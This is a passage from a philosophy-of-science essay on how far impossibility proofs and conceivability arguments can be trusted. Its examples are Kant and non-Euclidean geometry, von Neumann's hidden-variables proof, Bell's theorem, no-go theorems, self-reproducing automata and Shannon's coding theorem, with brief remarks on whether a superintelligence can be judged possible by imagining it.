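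Some Kantians go further and say that Euclid's geometry still comes first, because Beltrami's proof assumes that it is consistent. But Bolyai and Lobachevsky had each found, inside their own three-dimensional space, a surface on which Euclid's plane geometry holds. Someone who assumed that their geometry was consistent could use that surface to show that Euclid's plane geometry is consistent too.

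General relativity is a more serious problem for Kant because it is a theory of the world we perceive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Early Philosophical Interpretations of General Relativity*, the physicist Max von Laue conceded in 1921 that "not every sentence" of Kant's *Critique* might survive it. Friedman (2002), in *Kant, Kuhn, and the Rationality of Science*, responds more systematically by making the a priori relative to a theory. According to Newton's first law, a body left to itself moves in a straight line. Physicists need an account of straightness before they can state or test this law, and Euclid's geometry supplied one. On this view Kant was right about "Newtonian physics, as a historically given theory" (Friedman, quoted in Weinert 2009), but Einstein's theory needs different principles. *Kant, Reichenbach, and the Fate of A Priori Principles* (de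 Boer 2010) recounts how Hans Reichenbach had developed a similar idea in 1920.

This keeps Kant's insight that a science has to take some principles for granted before it can test anything, but gives up the claim that these principles hold for all possible experience. According to *Constitutive principles versus comprehensibility conditions in post-Kantian physics*, the new principles also lack the self-evidence that Kant's had. Einstein said in 1924 that anyone who no longer expected a priori principles to be safe from all future physics should probably not call himself a Kantian. The abandoned claim matters most for deciding how confident to be, because a physicist in 1790 could have known that Euclid's geometry was indispensable to the physics of the day without having reason to be sure it would remain so.

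### From conceiving to possibility

Locke and Saccheri treated what they could not conceive, or found repugnant, as impossible. Philosophers more often argue that something is possible because they can conceive of it. This inference can also fail. Generations of geometers could conceive of a proof of the parallel postulate from Euclid's other postulates and spent years looking for it, but no such proof is possible.

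We can also conceive of things that the laws of physics forbid, such as an object travelling at a billion metres per second, more than three times the speed of light. At most, this shows that the laws could have been different. Philosophers call this metaphysical possibility. Most defenders of arguments from conceivability hope to establish only this kind of possibility, which leaves open what engineers could build.

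In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Yablo gave an influential account of how conceiving could be evidence of possibility. To conceive of something, in his sense, is to imagine a situation and take it to be one in which that thing is true. Failing to notice a contradiction is not enough. A geometer who pictures a crowd applauding a proof of the parallel postulate has not imagined the proof itself. Yablo regards conceiving as fallible evidence, like perception. When it misleads us, we can typically trace the error to a fact we did not know or whose relevance we missed.

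David Chalmers wants a stronger link, so he needs a stricter notion of conceiving. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, he calls a hypothesis *prima facie* conceivable for someone who cannot rule it out a priori on first consideration, and *ideally* conceivable if nobody could rule it out a priori even on ideal reflection. A proof of the parallel postulate was only prima facie conceivable, since better reasoning eventually ruled it out. Chalmers also distinguishes negative conceivability, where we cannot rule something out, from positive conceivability, where we can imagine a coherent situation in which it holds. A situation is coherent if we could keep filling in details without ever meeting a contradiction.

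Chalmers also has an answer to a standard counterexample. It seems conceivable that water is not H2O, yet most philosophers think water could not have been anything else. He would say we are conceiving of a world in which the clear liquid in rivers and lakes turns out to be a different substance. That world is possible, and our only mistake is calling its liquid water.

Given these distinctions, Chalmers can hold that ideal conceivability guarantees possibility, and the known counterexamples do not clearly refute him. But a person actually has only a prima facie conception and a hope that it would survive ideal reflection. Suppose Chalmers's principle is certain and someone is 90% sure that their conception would survive. By the formula for flawed arguments, their credence in the possibility should be 0.9 plus a tenth of whatever it would be if the conception failed. They also need grounds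 for being 90% sure, since even a skilled mathematician can work through a hypothesis at length and still misjudge it, as Saccheri did in his book.

### Possibilities far from ordinary life

Peter van Inwagen doubts that we can make such judgements at all once we move far enough from familiar things. He accepts that we know many everyday possibilities. Vallicella's *Notes on Van Inwagen on Modal Epistemology* gives a trivial example: if I see that the cat has escaped, I know that it was possible for it to escape. We also know that the furniture in a room could be arranged differently. But van Inwagen denies that we can know, or even reasonably believe, that there could be disembodied souls or a perfect being of the kind some arguments for God's existence require. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) lists these among the possibilities he considers too remote.

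Van Inwagen compares our sense of the possible with our sense of distance. We can judge the distance of a nearby tree well enough by eye. Before astronomy, people judged distances in the sky the same way and were badly wrong. A well-known example of his is transparent iron. Many people would say they can imagine it, but they are probably picturing a heavy, see-through metal. They have not imagined how the atoms would have to be arranged for light to pass, or whether the result would still be iron. According to Visser (2019), van Inwagen says that philosophers who think they can conceive of it "are fooling themselves" and attributes one philosopher's confidence about such matters to "immersion in a certain philosophical environment".

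Critics object that van Inwagen never justifies his presumption against remote claims. *Van Inwagen's Nod to John Seddon* (2021) answers that they have overlooked one of his sources, a 1972 paper by Seddon on logical possibility. Geometry gives the presumption some support too. Intuition about straight lines worked very well for figures on paper but failed for lines that go on without limit.

Van Inwagen also argues that Yablo's account leads to his own sceptical conclusion, since we rarely imagine a remote situation in enough detail to tell whether the claim is true in it. Peter Hawke defends this argument in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*. Margot Strohminger and Juhani Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* (2018), find two problems in Yablo's account that they think undermine it, and then ask whether a different account could support the same scepticism. *Modal epistemology made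 concrete* raises another objection, that doubts about conceivability threaten a well-established philosophical practice. They do, but van Inwagen's complaint is that philosophers who rely on this practice claim knowledge they don't have.

A superintelligence, at least as people usually imagine one, seems to fall on the far side of van Inwagen's line. People picture what it does, such as designing a factory overnight or outwitting a government, but not the machinery that would let it do these things. As with the transparent iron, being able to picture a paperclip maximiser is therefore weak evidence that one is possible. People who discuss such machines every day will find them easier to imagine, but that ease may come from their social circle.

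Whatever is actual is possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* notes, and machines already plan, predict and beat every human at chess. A superintelligence somewhat better than the best human experts in every field would be a modest step from things we know. A mind that surpassed us as far as we surpass mice would be a much larger step, and we could infer much less about it from our experience of clever people and chess programs.

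Van Inwagen's comparison with astronomy also suggests a better way to judge remote cases. Astronomers learned the distances of the Moon and planets by reasoning from measurements. The equivalent for a possible mind would be to describe how it works in terms of parts whose behaviour we already understand, much as Beltrami built his non-Euclidean plane from an ordinary disc. Until someone does that, van Inwagen's doubt applies to both sides. Anyone who finds it inconceivable that a brilliant mind could devote itself to something pointless is also judging a remote case by intuition, as Saccheri did when he rejected the acute angle.

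## Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof about quantum physics. For the next thirty years, many physicists believed it showed that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Its mathematics was sound, unlike that of the attempted proofs of the parallel postulate, but it needed an assumption that nobody had a good reason to accept. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a working theory of the kind the proof seemed to rule out.

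### What hidden variables would be

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities. Physicists can prepare a thousand atoms in the same quantum state, measure the same property of each and get different results. One possible explanation is that the atoms differed in ways the quantum state leaves out, and that these differences determined each result in advance. Physicists call the missing facts hidden variables.

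In the theory of gases, statistical laws about pressure and temperature rest on the definite motions of individual molecules. Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, describes the hope that a more detailed picture might likewise explain the predictions of quantum mechanics while leaving them intact.

Mermin argues that the uncertainty principle, the obvious objection to hidden variables, does not rule them out. On his reading, the principle only means that physicists cannot prepare a *group* of particles in which neither position nor momentum varies. Each particle in the group may still have a definite value of both, although nobody can measure the two exactly at the same time and the usual view is that a particle does not have both.

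Von Neumann seemed to close this gap. He concluded that "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false" for any description other than the statistical one to be possible.

### The proof

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, identify four assumptions in von Neumann's argument. Two are about Exp(R), the average result of measuring a quantity R on a large collection of systems.

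- Every quantity has an average, which is never negative if the quantity itself cannot be negative.
- Averages add, so that Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S), even if nobody can measure R and S together.

The others link quantities to operators, which are mathematical objects that behave like square tables of numbers.

- Each quantity corresponds to exactly one operator, and the square of the quantity corresponds to the square of the operator (and likewise for other functions).
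- The sum of two quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

Von Neumann first broke each operator down into a weighted sum of simple pieces. Because averages add, the average of the whole is the weighted sum of the averages of the pieces. It follows that

Exp(R) = Tr(UR)

where U is an operator that describes the collection of systems, and Tr (the trace) adds up the entries on the diagonal of the table.

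If hidden variables fix every result, then measuring a quantity R gives the same result r on all systems whose hidden variables have the same values. Von Neumann called a collection of such systems *dispersion-free* because the results have no spread. The average of R is r and the average of R² is r², so Exp(R²) = Exp(R)² for every quantity R.

Some quantities answer yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing, so in a dispersion-free collection the average p of such a quantity must satisfy p = p², which means p is either 0 or 1. For every quantum state, one of these questions is whether a measurement would find the system in that state. According to the trace formula, p changes smoothly as one state changes smoothly into another. Since p cannot move smoothly between 0 and 1 without taking values in between, it must be the same for every state. If p is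 always 0, the system is never in any state, and if p is always 1, the system is in several mutually exclusive states at once. Von Neumann therefore concluded that dispersion-free collections, and with them hidden variables, are impossible.

Von Neumann also argued that systems in the same quantum state cannot be divided into groups with different averages, as hidden variables would require. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, remark that critics seem not to have challenged this second argument. But it relies on the same trace formula as the first, so it is no more reliable than the assumption that averages add.

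### Two spin components

Electrons have a property called spin, which physicists can measure along any direction by turning a magnet. In suitable units, the result is always +1 or −1. Nobody can measure the spin along two perpendicular directions, x and y, at the same time.

If hidden variables fix the spins along both x and y, each as +1 or −1, the two values can add up only to −2, 0 or 2. Quantum mechanics also has a combined quantity, "x spin plus y spin", which equals √2 times the spin along the diagonal halfway between x and y. The diagonal spin is always +1 or −1, so the combined quantity is always +√2 or −√2, about ±1.41. In a dispersion-free collection, the average of a quantity is the one value that every system has. So if averages added there, −2, 0 or 2 would have to equal ±1.41, which is impossible.

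This is how the physicist John Bell reduced von Neumann's proof to a few lines in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966). He then asked why anyone should expect the values to add, since measuring the combined quantity means turning the magnet to a third position, which is a separate experiment. Averages over a whole quantum state do add, but that is a peculiar fact about quantum states, and a hidden-variable theory has to reproduce it only after averaging over the hidden variables.

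Bell supported this point with a working model. Each particle carries a hidden number λ, equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and ½. The particles are in a quantum state that guarantees +1 along x, and they are measured along a direction at an angle θ of up to 90° from x. The result is +1 if λ is greater than −½ cos θ, and −1 otherwise. The chance of +1 is then ½ + ½ cos θ, exactly as in quantum mechanics. The model gives these values for the three measurements in the example.

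| Hidden number λ | Share of particles | x | y | x and y added | Combined quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 50% | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| −0.354 to 0 | 35.4% | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.41 |
| Below −0.354 | 14.6% | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ for every particle, but their averages are equal. Bell attached no physical meaning to λ. He only wanted to prove that a hidden-variable model could match quantum mechanics for a single spin, and one artificial example was enough to prove it.

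### From 1932 to 1966

The German philosopher Grete Hermann published the same objection in 1935, before Bell did. She pointed out that averages add for any collection that a quantum state fully describes, but might not add for a smaller group picked out by a new feature. Assuming that they always add means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann was trying to prove, so she called his argument circular.

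Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, recounts that Hermann sent an earlier version of her essay to several leading physicists in 1933, and that Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg read it. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker replied on Bohr's behalf, conceding that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic theory. But Hermann published the essay in the journal of a small Kantian school, and her four-page summary for scientists did not mention von Neumann. She had also come to agree with Heisenberg that hidden variables were not worth looking for. She wanted to save Kant's principle that every event has a cause, and she thought quantum mechanics already satisfied it.

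Louis de Broglie had proposed a theory of the supposedly impossible kind in 1926–27, before von Neumann's proof, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem*, and Bohm published a more complete version in 1952. In Bohm's theory, every particle has a definite position at all times, and a wave guides its motion. The theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, but some measurements do not reveal a value the particle already had. For example, a particle shut in a box can be at rest until a physicist measures its momentum. The measurement changes the wave, which sets the particle moving, so the physicist records a momentum that the particle did not have earlier. Albert Einstein and Wolfgang Pauli disliked this feature, but the theory is still a counterexample to the claim that hidden variables are impossible.

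In 1963 the physicists Josef-Maria Jauch and Constantin Piron still described von Neumann's proof as an "early and rather decisive answer". Bell's paper was delayed further. Mermin says the manuscript lay in a drawer at the journal's office for over a year, and the American Physical Society blames misfiling and unreturned mail.

The error lasted partly because of von Neumann's reputation. *Research on Hidden Variable Theories*, a review of the field, suggests that critics would have spoken up much sooner if someone less eminent had written the proof. *Hidden Variables, Non Contextuality and Einstein-Locality in Quantum Mechanics* reports that Bohr publicly endorsed the proof at a 1938 conference in Warsaw. It also quotes a recollection that Bohr's followers would mention the proof without explaining it, and that von Neumann's name and the word "proof" were enough to silence objectors.

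Physicists also had little incentive to check the proof, because most of them had never expected hidden variables to exist. The book had no English translation until 1955, and Bell said he had to wait for one before he could study the argument. Mermin wonders whether the people who cited the proof had read it.

By 1950, Hermann's refutation had been in print for fifteen years, but it was not well known. It would therefore have been natural to count the eighteen years since the proof's publication as evidence that the proof was sound.

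### Whether von Neumann claimed less

Some philosophers and physicists think Bell and Hermann misread von Neumann. *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub, 2010) made this case first, and Dieks extended it. Dieks points out that von Neumann said only that hidden variables would require essential changes to quantum mechanics as it then stood. Von Neumann also wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say that causality had been done away with, since quantum mechanics had gaps and might even be false.

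Bub and Dieks treat the rule that averages add as a definition. If nobody can measure R and S together, it is unclear what "R + S" means. In their view, von Neumann defined it as the quantity whose average is always the sum of the averages of R and S, and a definition cannot be a false assumption. They also show that he knew measuring a sum may require its own experiment. His example was the energy of an electron in an atom, which has one part that depends on momentum and another on position. Physicists find the energy from the light the atom gives off, without measuring the parts and adding them.

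On this reading, von Neumann proved that a hidden-variable theory must break the usual link between quantities and operators. Bohm's theory breaks it, because the momentum a physicist measures is not the momentum the particle had before the measurement. Bohm heard that von Neumann considered the theory correct and "even elegant", and Dieks found no sign that von Neumann felt refuted.

Mermin and Schack answer that von Neumann's assumptions already contain another definition of the sum, as the quantity that corresponds to the sum of the two operators. That definition doesn't settle whether averages add for systems with particular hidden values. A theory in which they don't add can still keep the operators and every prediction of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann missed this easier option. He blamed only the assumptions about operators, so he thought quantum mechanics would have to be false.

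Whether von Neumann made a grave error is still disputed. Mitsch (2021), in *Hilbert-Style Axiomatic Completion*, rejects the claim that he did. Golub and Lamoreaux, who want to rehabilitate his analysis, suspect a mistranslation. In the English edition he promises to "prove" something about hidden parameters, but the German word, *prüfen*, means "examine". A mistranslation cannot explain how the proof was read before the translation appeared, and Golub and Lamoreaux acknowledge that Hermann probably read the German.

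Mermin and Schack's reading of the text is more convincing, since von Neumann's talk of quantum mechanics being "objectively false" is hard to reconcile with a modest claim. But both sides accept that the theorem excludes only some hidden-variable theories. If Bub and Dieks are right about what he meant, the mistake was made by other physicists, who forgot his conditions when they translated the theorem into a claim about the world. De Broglie, one of those physicists, admitted in 1953 that he had overrated the theorem's scope, although he had himself proposed a theory that it did not exclude.

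### Bell's own theorem

Other proofs seemed to do without von Neumann's doubtful assumption. Bell derived one from a 1957 result by Andrew Gleason. It requires values to add only for quantities that physicists can measure together, yet it still excludes dispersion-free states for every system more complicated than a single electron spin. Bell found that this proof also had a hidden assumption, that measuring a quantity gives the same result whatever else is measured alongside it. He thought the result could reasonably depend on the whole experimental arrangement, since different combinations of measurements need different apparatus.

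Bell did think it reasonable to demand that a measurement's result not depend on distant apparatus. Bohm's theory violates this demand, which physicists call locality, and Bell wanted to know whether every hidden-variable theory must. He found the answer after writing his critique of von Neumann but published it first, in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen paradox* (Bell, 1964). He notes there that hidden variables cause no difficulty for a single particle, but they do for pairs of particles.

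The simplest version of his theorem comes from John Clauser and three colleagues in 1969. A source sends two particles to distant laboratories, and each laboratory chooses between two measurements with results of +1 or −1. Suppose hidden variables fix all the results in advance, and neither particle's results depend on the choice made in the other laboratory. Call the first particle's results a and a′, and the second particle's b and b′. Then

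ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

Since b and b′ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2. The total is therefore +2 or −2 for every pair of particles, so its average over many pairs lies between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to 2√2, about 2.83, for suitable particles and measurements.

Bell's theorem also adds quantities that nobody can measure together, but here the addition is legitimate because a, a′, b and b′ are ordinary numbers if hidden variables fix all four results. Each laboratory can make only one of its two measurements on each particle, so experimenters have to estimate the four products from different pairs of particles. This requires the further assumption that the choice of measurements is independent of the hidden variables.

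Quantum mechanics and local hidden variables predict different numbers, so physicists could test them. Experiments from the 1970s onwards favoured quantum mechanics but left loopholes. In some experiments, a signal at the speed of light could have travelled between the laboratories in time to affect the results. In others, the detectors missed so many particles that the particles they detected might not have been typical. In 2015, teams in Delft, Vienna and Boulder each closed both loopholes in a single experiment. The Delft group used electrons in diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart and measured an average of 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20.

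These experiments are strong evidence against any theory that combines hidden variables with locality and independent choices, but not against Bohm's theory, which gives up locality. People who cite Bell's theorem as proof that no deterministic theory is possible therefore repeat the old mistake about von Neumann's proof.

### What follows from an impossibility theorem

Physicists call a result of this kind a no-go theorem. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, analyses such a theorem as a contradiction between a goal, physical assumptions, a mathematical structure that represents those assumptions, and a framework. The goal might be a hidden-variable theory, and the framework may be an established theory, a simple model or pure mathematics. Sometimes there are also background assumptions that physicists would be very reluctant to give up. At least one of these elements has to go, but logic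 does not determine which. Physicists usually give up the goal, because it is the only element that nobody has yet achieved.

A no-go theorem should lower confidence in the goal more when the other elements are more secure. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in the goal and 0.9 in all the other elements being right, and treats the two as independent. On learning that both cannot be true, they should lower their credence in the goal to about 0.09. If their credence in the other elements had been only 0.6, they should lower it to about 0.29. A hidden assumption makes the other elements look more secure than they are.

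Dardashti's main example comes from particle physics. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics unchanged. Some symmetries involve space and time, such as rotating an experiment. Others are internal, such as exchanging protons for neutrons, which makes almost no difference to the force that binds atomic nuclei. In the 1960s physicists hoped to combine the two kinds into one larger symmetry whose parts would affect each other. This might have explained why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass, and it would have grouped particles with different spins into one family.

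Theorems by William McGlinn in 1964 and Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh in 1965 suggested that this was impossible. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved a more general version, in which the two kinds of symmetry can coexist only without interacting. They listed five conditions and called one of them "both technical and ugly". Their result ended most work on the problem.

Coleman and Mandula's theorem also needed a condition that was not on the list, namely that symmetries are represented by Lie algebras. These describe how much the order of two operations A and B matters, using the difference AB − BA. In a graded Lie algebra, some operations obey rules about AB + BA instead. This more general structure allows the two kinds of symmetry to combine, and the result is supersymmetry, which links particles of different spin.

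Three groups, two in the Soviet Union and one in the West, found supersymmetry independently between 1971 and 1974. None of them was trying to get round Coleman and Mandula's theorem, and none of their first papers mentioned it. They did not realise that they were using graded Lie algebras, which mathematicians had introduced in the mid-1950s, more than ten years before the theorem was proved. Supersymmetry may not describe the real world, and Dardashti (2016), in *Challenging Scientific Methodology*, notes that it had no empirical support after decades of work. But the theorem had seemed to rule out any such combination even in theory.

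Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are, at first, better as guides to new theories than as reasons to stop looking. He worries most about the mathematical structure, because experiments provide little evidence about which structure to use and nobody can list all the alternatives. But his examples do not show how often no-go theorems fail, since he picked several because physicists had found a way round them. He also accepts that a theorem becomes more convincing if people explore the alternatives and none of them works. This happened in part for the Coleman–Mandula theorem in 1975, when Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius extended it to graded Lie algebras and found that supersymmetry was essentially the only new possibility.

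## Proofs of possibility that held: self-copying machines and reliable codes

In September 1948, sixteen years after he published his proof against hidden variables, von Neumann gave a lecture arguing that a machine could build a copy of itself. In the same year Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Labs, proved that people could send messages over a noisy line with as few errors as they liked, without slowing transmission almost to a stop. Both men claimed that something was possible when most people would have expected otherwise, and both were right. But nobody implemented von Neumann's machine on a computer until 1994, and engineers took about as long to find practical codes that came close to Shannon's limit.

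### Why a machine seems unable to copy itself

The fullest account of the first argument is in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann died. Von Neumann starts from two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things produce others like themselves, and over many generations they have produced far more complicated ones. But a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes. It needs both a complete description of the product and the equipment to carry out that description, so it seems that a machine can only build something simpler than itself.

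A machine that copies itself has to contain a full description of itself. Because the description is part of the machine, it has to include a description of the description, and so on without end. In one of von Neumann's designs, the machine occupies a rectangle on a grid, and its description takes up at least two squares for every square in the rectangle, so the description can't fit inside.

The machine might instead examine itself and build the copy from what it finds. Von Neumann rejected this because the machine would have to stimulate each part to find out its state, which could set off other parts and change the original halfway through the copying. He also suspected that self-examination would lead to logical paradoxes. A written description avoids the first problem because it stays the same while the machine reads it.

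### Constructor, copier and controller

Von Neumann's solution has three devices and a tape. The tape φ(X) describes a machine X. The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X from parts in its surroundings. The copier, B, duplicates any tape without carrying out the instructions on it. The controller, C, switches on the copier and then the constructor, attaches one copy of the tape to the new machine, and releases the two together.

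Given φ(X), these devices produce X + φ(X). Nothing has copied itself yet. But X can be any machine, so let it be A + B + C. Then

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

and the machine has built a copy of itself, tape included.

There is no regress, because the tape describes only the three devices and not itself. The copier makes the new machine's tape by duplicating the old one. It doesn't need a description of the tape, just as a photocopier doesn't need a description of the page. So the machine uses the same tape both as material to copy and as instructions to follow.

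The same trick works in English:

*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who obeys this will write out the whole instruction again, including the part in quotation marks.

Von Neumann considered whether the argument was circular, since the description that the controller handles includes the controller itself. He replied that he had defined all three devices for an arbitrary X before choosing a particular one, so he could choose an X that included them.

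He also wanted the machine to do more than copy itself, since even a growing crystal does that in a sense. His machine can pass on changes. Suppose the tape also describes a fourth device, D, which plays no part in reproduction. If a random error alters the description of D, the offspring will have a different device and will pass the altered description on. An error in the description of A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile. Biologists see much the same pattern in mutations.

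### DNA and the first computer version

Cells use DNA in these two ways. They read genes as instructions for making proteins, and before dividing they copy the whole molecule, whatever it encodes. Von Neumann described this arrangement before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, however, his description came after Oswald Avery's group identified DNA as the carrier of heredity in 1944. He did not predict any of the chemistry. He also pointed out a difference, that a gene probably holds a few cues for building an organism rather than a complete description of one.

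If living things count as machines, his conclusion was already known to be true in 1948, and he added an explanation of how it could be true. In the formula for flawed arguments, P(X | not A) was therefore high from the start, because bacteria copy themselves whether or not his design had a flaw.

Von Neumann first imagined a self-copying machine floating among loose girders, "muscles", and devices for welding and cutting. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested something easier to analyse, and von Neumann switched to an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its present state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann worked on this version in 1952 and 1953 but never finished it. The plans stopped before the tape unit was complete, and Burks found many errors in the manuscript, some of which needed considerable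 redesign. He corrected them all and showed how to finish the machine.

Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili first implemented the design on a computer in 1994. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes how they extended the rule for the cells, partly to let signals cross. The body of their machine had 6,329 cells and its tape had 145,315. Making one copy needed about 63 billion steps, which would take two years at a thousand steps per second, and they had not yet seen it finish when they published. By 2008 better software had cut the time to minutes, and William Buckley had published machines that copy themselves under von Neumann's original 29-state rule.

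Von Neumann said he could not show that his construction was the best or that its assumptions were the weakest possible. He guessed that a machine would need millions of parts to build anything as complicated as itself. A 2012 version on the extended grid has fewer than 13,000 cells, including the tape, although a cell is not quite the same as one of his parts. According to Pesavento, Christopher Langton later showed that a pattern can copy itself without being able to build anything else, which removes the most demanding requirement.

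Von Neumann did not show how to build such a machine out of metal. He assumed an unlimited supply of finished parts and put off the problem of fuel. He admitted that taking the parts for granted threw out half the problem, and that "it may be the more important half". The grid version also cannot tolerate faults, which is one reason Pesavento considers it a poor model of living things.

The proof also does not show how likely such a machine is to appear without a designer. Von Neumann thought it "a miracle of the first magnitude" that living organisms exist at all. He added that reproduction makes this less surprising, because a single accident is enough to start with. But the probability of that accident cannot be derived from his design.

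### Sending messages through noise

Von Neumann's other main concern in this field was how a system can stay reliable when its parts sometimes fail. Shannon had solved a similar problem for messages, and he later surveyed von Neumann's work in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958).

Suppose a line carries bits, each a 0 or a 1, and noise flips 11% of them at random. The obvious remedy is repetition. The sender transmits every bit three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. The vote goes wrong if noise flips two or three of the copies, and the chance of that is

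3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³ ≈ 0.034

About 3.4% of the bits still come out wrong, and the line now carries only a third of a message bit per use. With more repetition, fewer bits come out wrong, but the line carries even less per use.

| Times each bit is sent | Rate (message bits per use) | Bits still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.39% |
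| 25 | 0.04 | 0.00005% |

It looks as though near-perfect reliability would force the rate down almost to zero. Shannon conceded that one would expect this, and then proved that it is false. Every noisy channel of the kind he studied has a *capacity*, and at any rate below it people can make errors as rare as they like by coding long stretches of the message together. For a line that flips a fraction p of its bits, the capacity is

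C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 0.11, this comes to almost exactly 0.5. A sender can therefore transmit 0.4 or even 0.49 message bits per use of this line with hardly any errors. Threefold repetition is both slower and much less reliable.

### Choosing a code at random

Shannon proved this without producing a good code. Suppose the sender wants to send 4,000 message bits in a block of 10,000, a rate of 0.4. A code for this is a list of 2^4000 codewords, one 10,000-bit string for each possible message. In his method, a fair coin toss decides every bit of every codeword, and the sender and receiver both get the finished list.

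The sender transmits a codeword, and noise flips about 1,100 of its bits. The receiver searches the list for a codeword that differs from the received string in at most 1,300 places. The search can fail in two ways. The noise may flip more than 1,300 bits, but the chance of that is below one in a hundred million. Or a wrong codeword may also lie within 1,300 places of the received string. Fewer than 2^5575 of the 2^10,000 possible strings are that close, so the chance that coin tosses made any particular wrong codeword one of them is below 2^−4425. There are almost 2^4000 wrong codewords, so the chance that at least one is that close is below 2^−425.

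So the receiver fails less than once in a hundred million blocks, averaged over all the codes the coin might have produced. The codes' failure rates can't all be above their average, so at least one code fails no more often than that. The proof therefore shows that a good code exists without identifying it.

Threefold repetition would use the line 12,000 times to send the same message and would leave about 135 of its bits wrong.

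Most of the codes are good. If the average failure rate is below one in a hundred million, then at most one code in a hundred can have a failure rate above one in a million. "Most" has a definite meaning here because Shannon stated how to choose the codes. Anyone who makes a counting argument about AI goals would likewise have to state how the goals are chosen.

The figure of 0.5 assumes that noise flips each bit independently. But lightning tends to corrupt many bits in a row, and an enemy jamming the line will choose which bits to corrupt. Engineers have to find out what kind of noise affects a real line before they can use the theorem to calculate its capacity.

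### Forty-five years to a practical code

Coin flips can produce a good code, but decoding it would take too much computation for anyone to use it. In the example, the receiver may have to check 2^4000 codewords, a number with more than 1,200 digits, and each extra message bit doubles the work. In *Channel Coding*, Costello and Forney (2006) name the computation needed for decoding as one of the two main obstacles to reaching the limit. Shannon thought the method of his proof would generally be impractical. He knew of no explicit codes that came close to the ideal, apart from trivial or limiting cases. He suspected this was because a good code looks random, which makes it hard to give a rule for it.

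For the first few decades, most researchers built codes with algebra. They tried to make every pair of codewords differ in as many places as possible, which guarantees that the receiver can correct a certain number of errors. The Swiss mathematician Marcel Golay found a code that uses 23 bits to carry 12 message bits and lets the receiver correct any three errors. But it was far from the limit. By Costello and Forney's figures, coding can in principle cut the energy needed per message bit by a factor of about 13, if the sender has unlimited bandwidth and accepts one error in 100,000 bits. With the usual decoding, Golay's code cut it by a factor of about 1.7. The code was very short, and its decoder first rounded each incoming signal to 0 or 1, which threw away the information about which signals were doubtful.

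Robert Gallager published a much better idea in 1962. His codes consist of many small checks, each requiring that a handful of bits contain an even number of 1s. The receiver starts with a rough estimate of every bit and uses the checks to improve the estimates over many rounds. The main danger is that estimates that travel round a short loop of checks can become too confident. MIT News compares this to a rumour, which people may take as confirmed because they keep hearing it from the same few friends. Gallager therefore designed his codes to avoid short loops. TU Berlin's *Overview of Practical Channel Codes* recounts that the codes then fell into neglect until David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered them in 1996.

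By then Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima had already presented turbo codes at a 1993 conference in Geneva. Turbo codes encode a message twice, the second time with its bits in a shuffled order. Two decoders then pass their estimates back and forth. According to *Coding Theory Series*, a set of lecture notes, many people in the audience assumed the results were wrong, and independent checks took months.

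The same notes put turbo codes 0.7 decibels from Shannon's limit, while TU Berlin's *References & Further Reading* gives 0.5. The figures probably refer to different limits, since the limit is nearly 0.2 decibels stricter for a sender limited to two signal levels. Either way, the codes needed only about 12 to 17% more power than the theoretical minimum. Newswise's *Closing in on the Perfect Code* describes this as reaching the limit, a slight exaggeration. Gallager's codes have since come closer, and wireless standards now include them.

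In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published polar codes, with a proof that they achieve capacity on a class of channels that includes the line with 11% noise. Encoding and decoding a block of N bits takes on the order of N log N steps, so a block of 16,384 bits takes a few hundred thousand. It had taken 61 years to get from Shannon's proof to a practical construction that provably achieves capacity.

Shannon's theorem was no better a guide to what engineers would build. A random code will almost certainly be good, but for decades engineers used codes that weren't, because they needed ones they could decode. The Reed–Muller codes of 1954, for example, are easy to decode, but as they get longer, either their rate or the fraction of errors they are guaranteed to correct falls towards zero. Costello and Forney point out that typical random codes do not have this weakness.

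### One author, two results

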